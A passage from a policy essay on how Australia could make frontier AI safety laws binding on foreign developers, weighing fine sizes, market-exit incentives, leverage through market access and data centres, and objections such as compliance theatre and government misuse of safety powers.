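Australia's planned laws will work only if companies in California would rather obey them than ignore them or leave Australia. The Queenslander's *Good cop, bad cop* (2026) quotes the security expert Olivia Shen, who thinks the government may copy the fines in another bill, which would penalise social media companies up to A$109.2 million. A developer with revenue of A$100 billion a year would take in that much in about ten hours. European data protection law allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue, or A$4 billion for the same developer. Toby Walsh told the Guardian that it is almost impossible to fine such companies enough, and wants the people in charge of them to be criminally liable.

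Shen worries about larger fines because a company can leave a market as small as Australia. Suppose a developer makes A$300 million a year in profit there, and obeying the law costs A$40 million. It will stay and comply. But if it expects to break the law anyway, and has a 10% chance each year of a A$4 billion fine, it expects to lose A$400 million a year and is better off leaving. A careful company with a 1% chance would expect to lose another A$40 million and would stay. A large fine therefore drives away careless companies first, which does little harm to safety, though Australians would lose their products. This calculation assumes that careful companies trust the regulator to distinguish them from careless ones.

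The government also has to be able to collect a fine. An Australian court can't easily seize a server in Texas, but the government can block local sales, refuse public contracts or withhold approval for a data centre. The planned standards use this kind of leverage by applying to companies that "want to operate" in Australia. Australia has little direct control over how OpenAI trains a prototype in America, but it can make the sale of ChatGPT in Sydney depend on how the company does so. A company with no sales or assets in Australia would feel much less pressure.

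Anna-Maria Arabia, the chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, thinks the regulator will be effective only if Australia becomes part of the supply chain for frontier AI. She wants to attract the machines that train models, and sees the country's copyright rules as the main barrier. A developer with a training centre in Australia would have more to lose there, but Australia's bargaining position changes once it offers concessions to get the investment. The government refused OpenAI's and Anthropic's requests for copyright exemptions and told them to negotiate licences, so it has shown that it can refuse companies it is still courting. The United States Studies Centre's *Sovereignty through managed dependence* suggests bargaining with other assets, including land, energy and gallium, a metal used in advanced chips. Under its proposal, Australia would host American data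 centres only in return for access to frontier models. Access is a sensible goal, but it doesn't give Australia any power over how developers behave, and a government that uses its leverage to get access will have less left to bargain for safety.

The company's home government may be the larger obstacle. When the United States restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models in June, Australia had no say. Washington could also object to penalties on American companies, as it has to other countries' rules for technology firms. Australia would be in a stronger position if it adopted the same reporting form and deadline as California, New York or the EU. Developers would spend little to comply, and a company that left Australia to escape the rules would still face them in much larger markets.

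### Objections to binding rules

Compliance can become a show, as the chemical industry's audits suggest. SB 53 is especially vulnerable to this because each company writes the standard it must meet.

Laws can answer this objection by making officials check conduct as well as paperwork, for example by having Australia's institute repeat a developer's tests. Even a weak disclosure law has some value because it makes it illegal for a company to misstate its compliance, whereas publishing an empty voluntary document was legal. But the objection holds for laws that only require publication, and a government that passes one should expect better documents but has no particular reason to expect safer models.

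The complaint that fixed compliance costs favour large firms is weaker when the law exempts small ones. Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed aiming regulation at the large businesses that develop the most powerful models, as American law often does in banking and insurance, where risky products also change quickly. Rules for a company can also cover everything it does, including prototypes that never go on sale. But a small company may build something dangerous, particularly as the cost of training a given model falls. California reduces this risk by making any developer whose model used enough computing power report critical incidents, which even a small firm can afford to do.

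The last objection is that governments can misuse safety powers. An official who can block a dangerous model can also block one that embarrasses the government, or pressure a developer that has refused to help with surveillance. A vague offence such as failing to take "reasonable steps" lets prosecutors choose from many targets. The worry is plausible. The United States Studies Centre's *Australia shouldn't try to build its own frontier AI* reports that Washington justified its June restrictions by pointing to the models' safety guardrails. The concern may have been genuine, but foreign customers who lost access could not verify it.

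In that example, the American government acted without any new safety law, which answers much of the objection. States already have power over AI companies through export controls, public contracts and secret requests, and they can often use it without explaining themselves. A good safety statute would limit that power as well as add to it. It could list the grounds for blocking a model, require published reasons, let the company appeal to a court quickly and make emergency orders expire after a month unless a judge renews them. These limits would slow the regulator in a real emergency, though a judge can hear an urgent case in a day.

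Australia has a particular reason to make its regulator independent of ministers, because the Medicare breach exposed failures by the government as well as by OpenAI. The next investigation may well find failures on both sides too, and a regulator that reports to the embarrassed minister will be under pressure to find only the company's mistakes.
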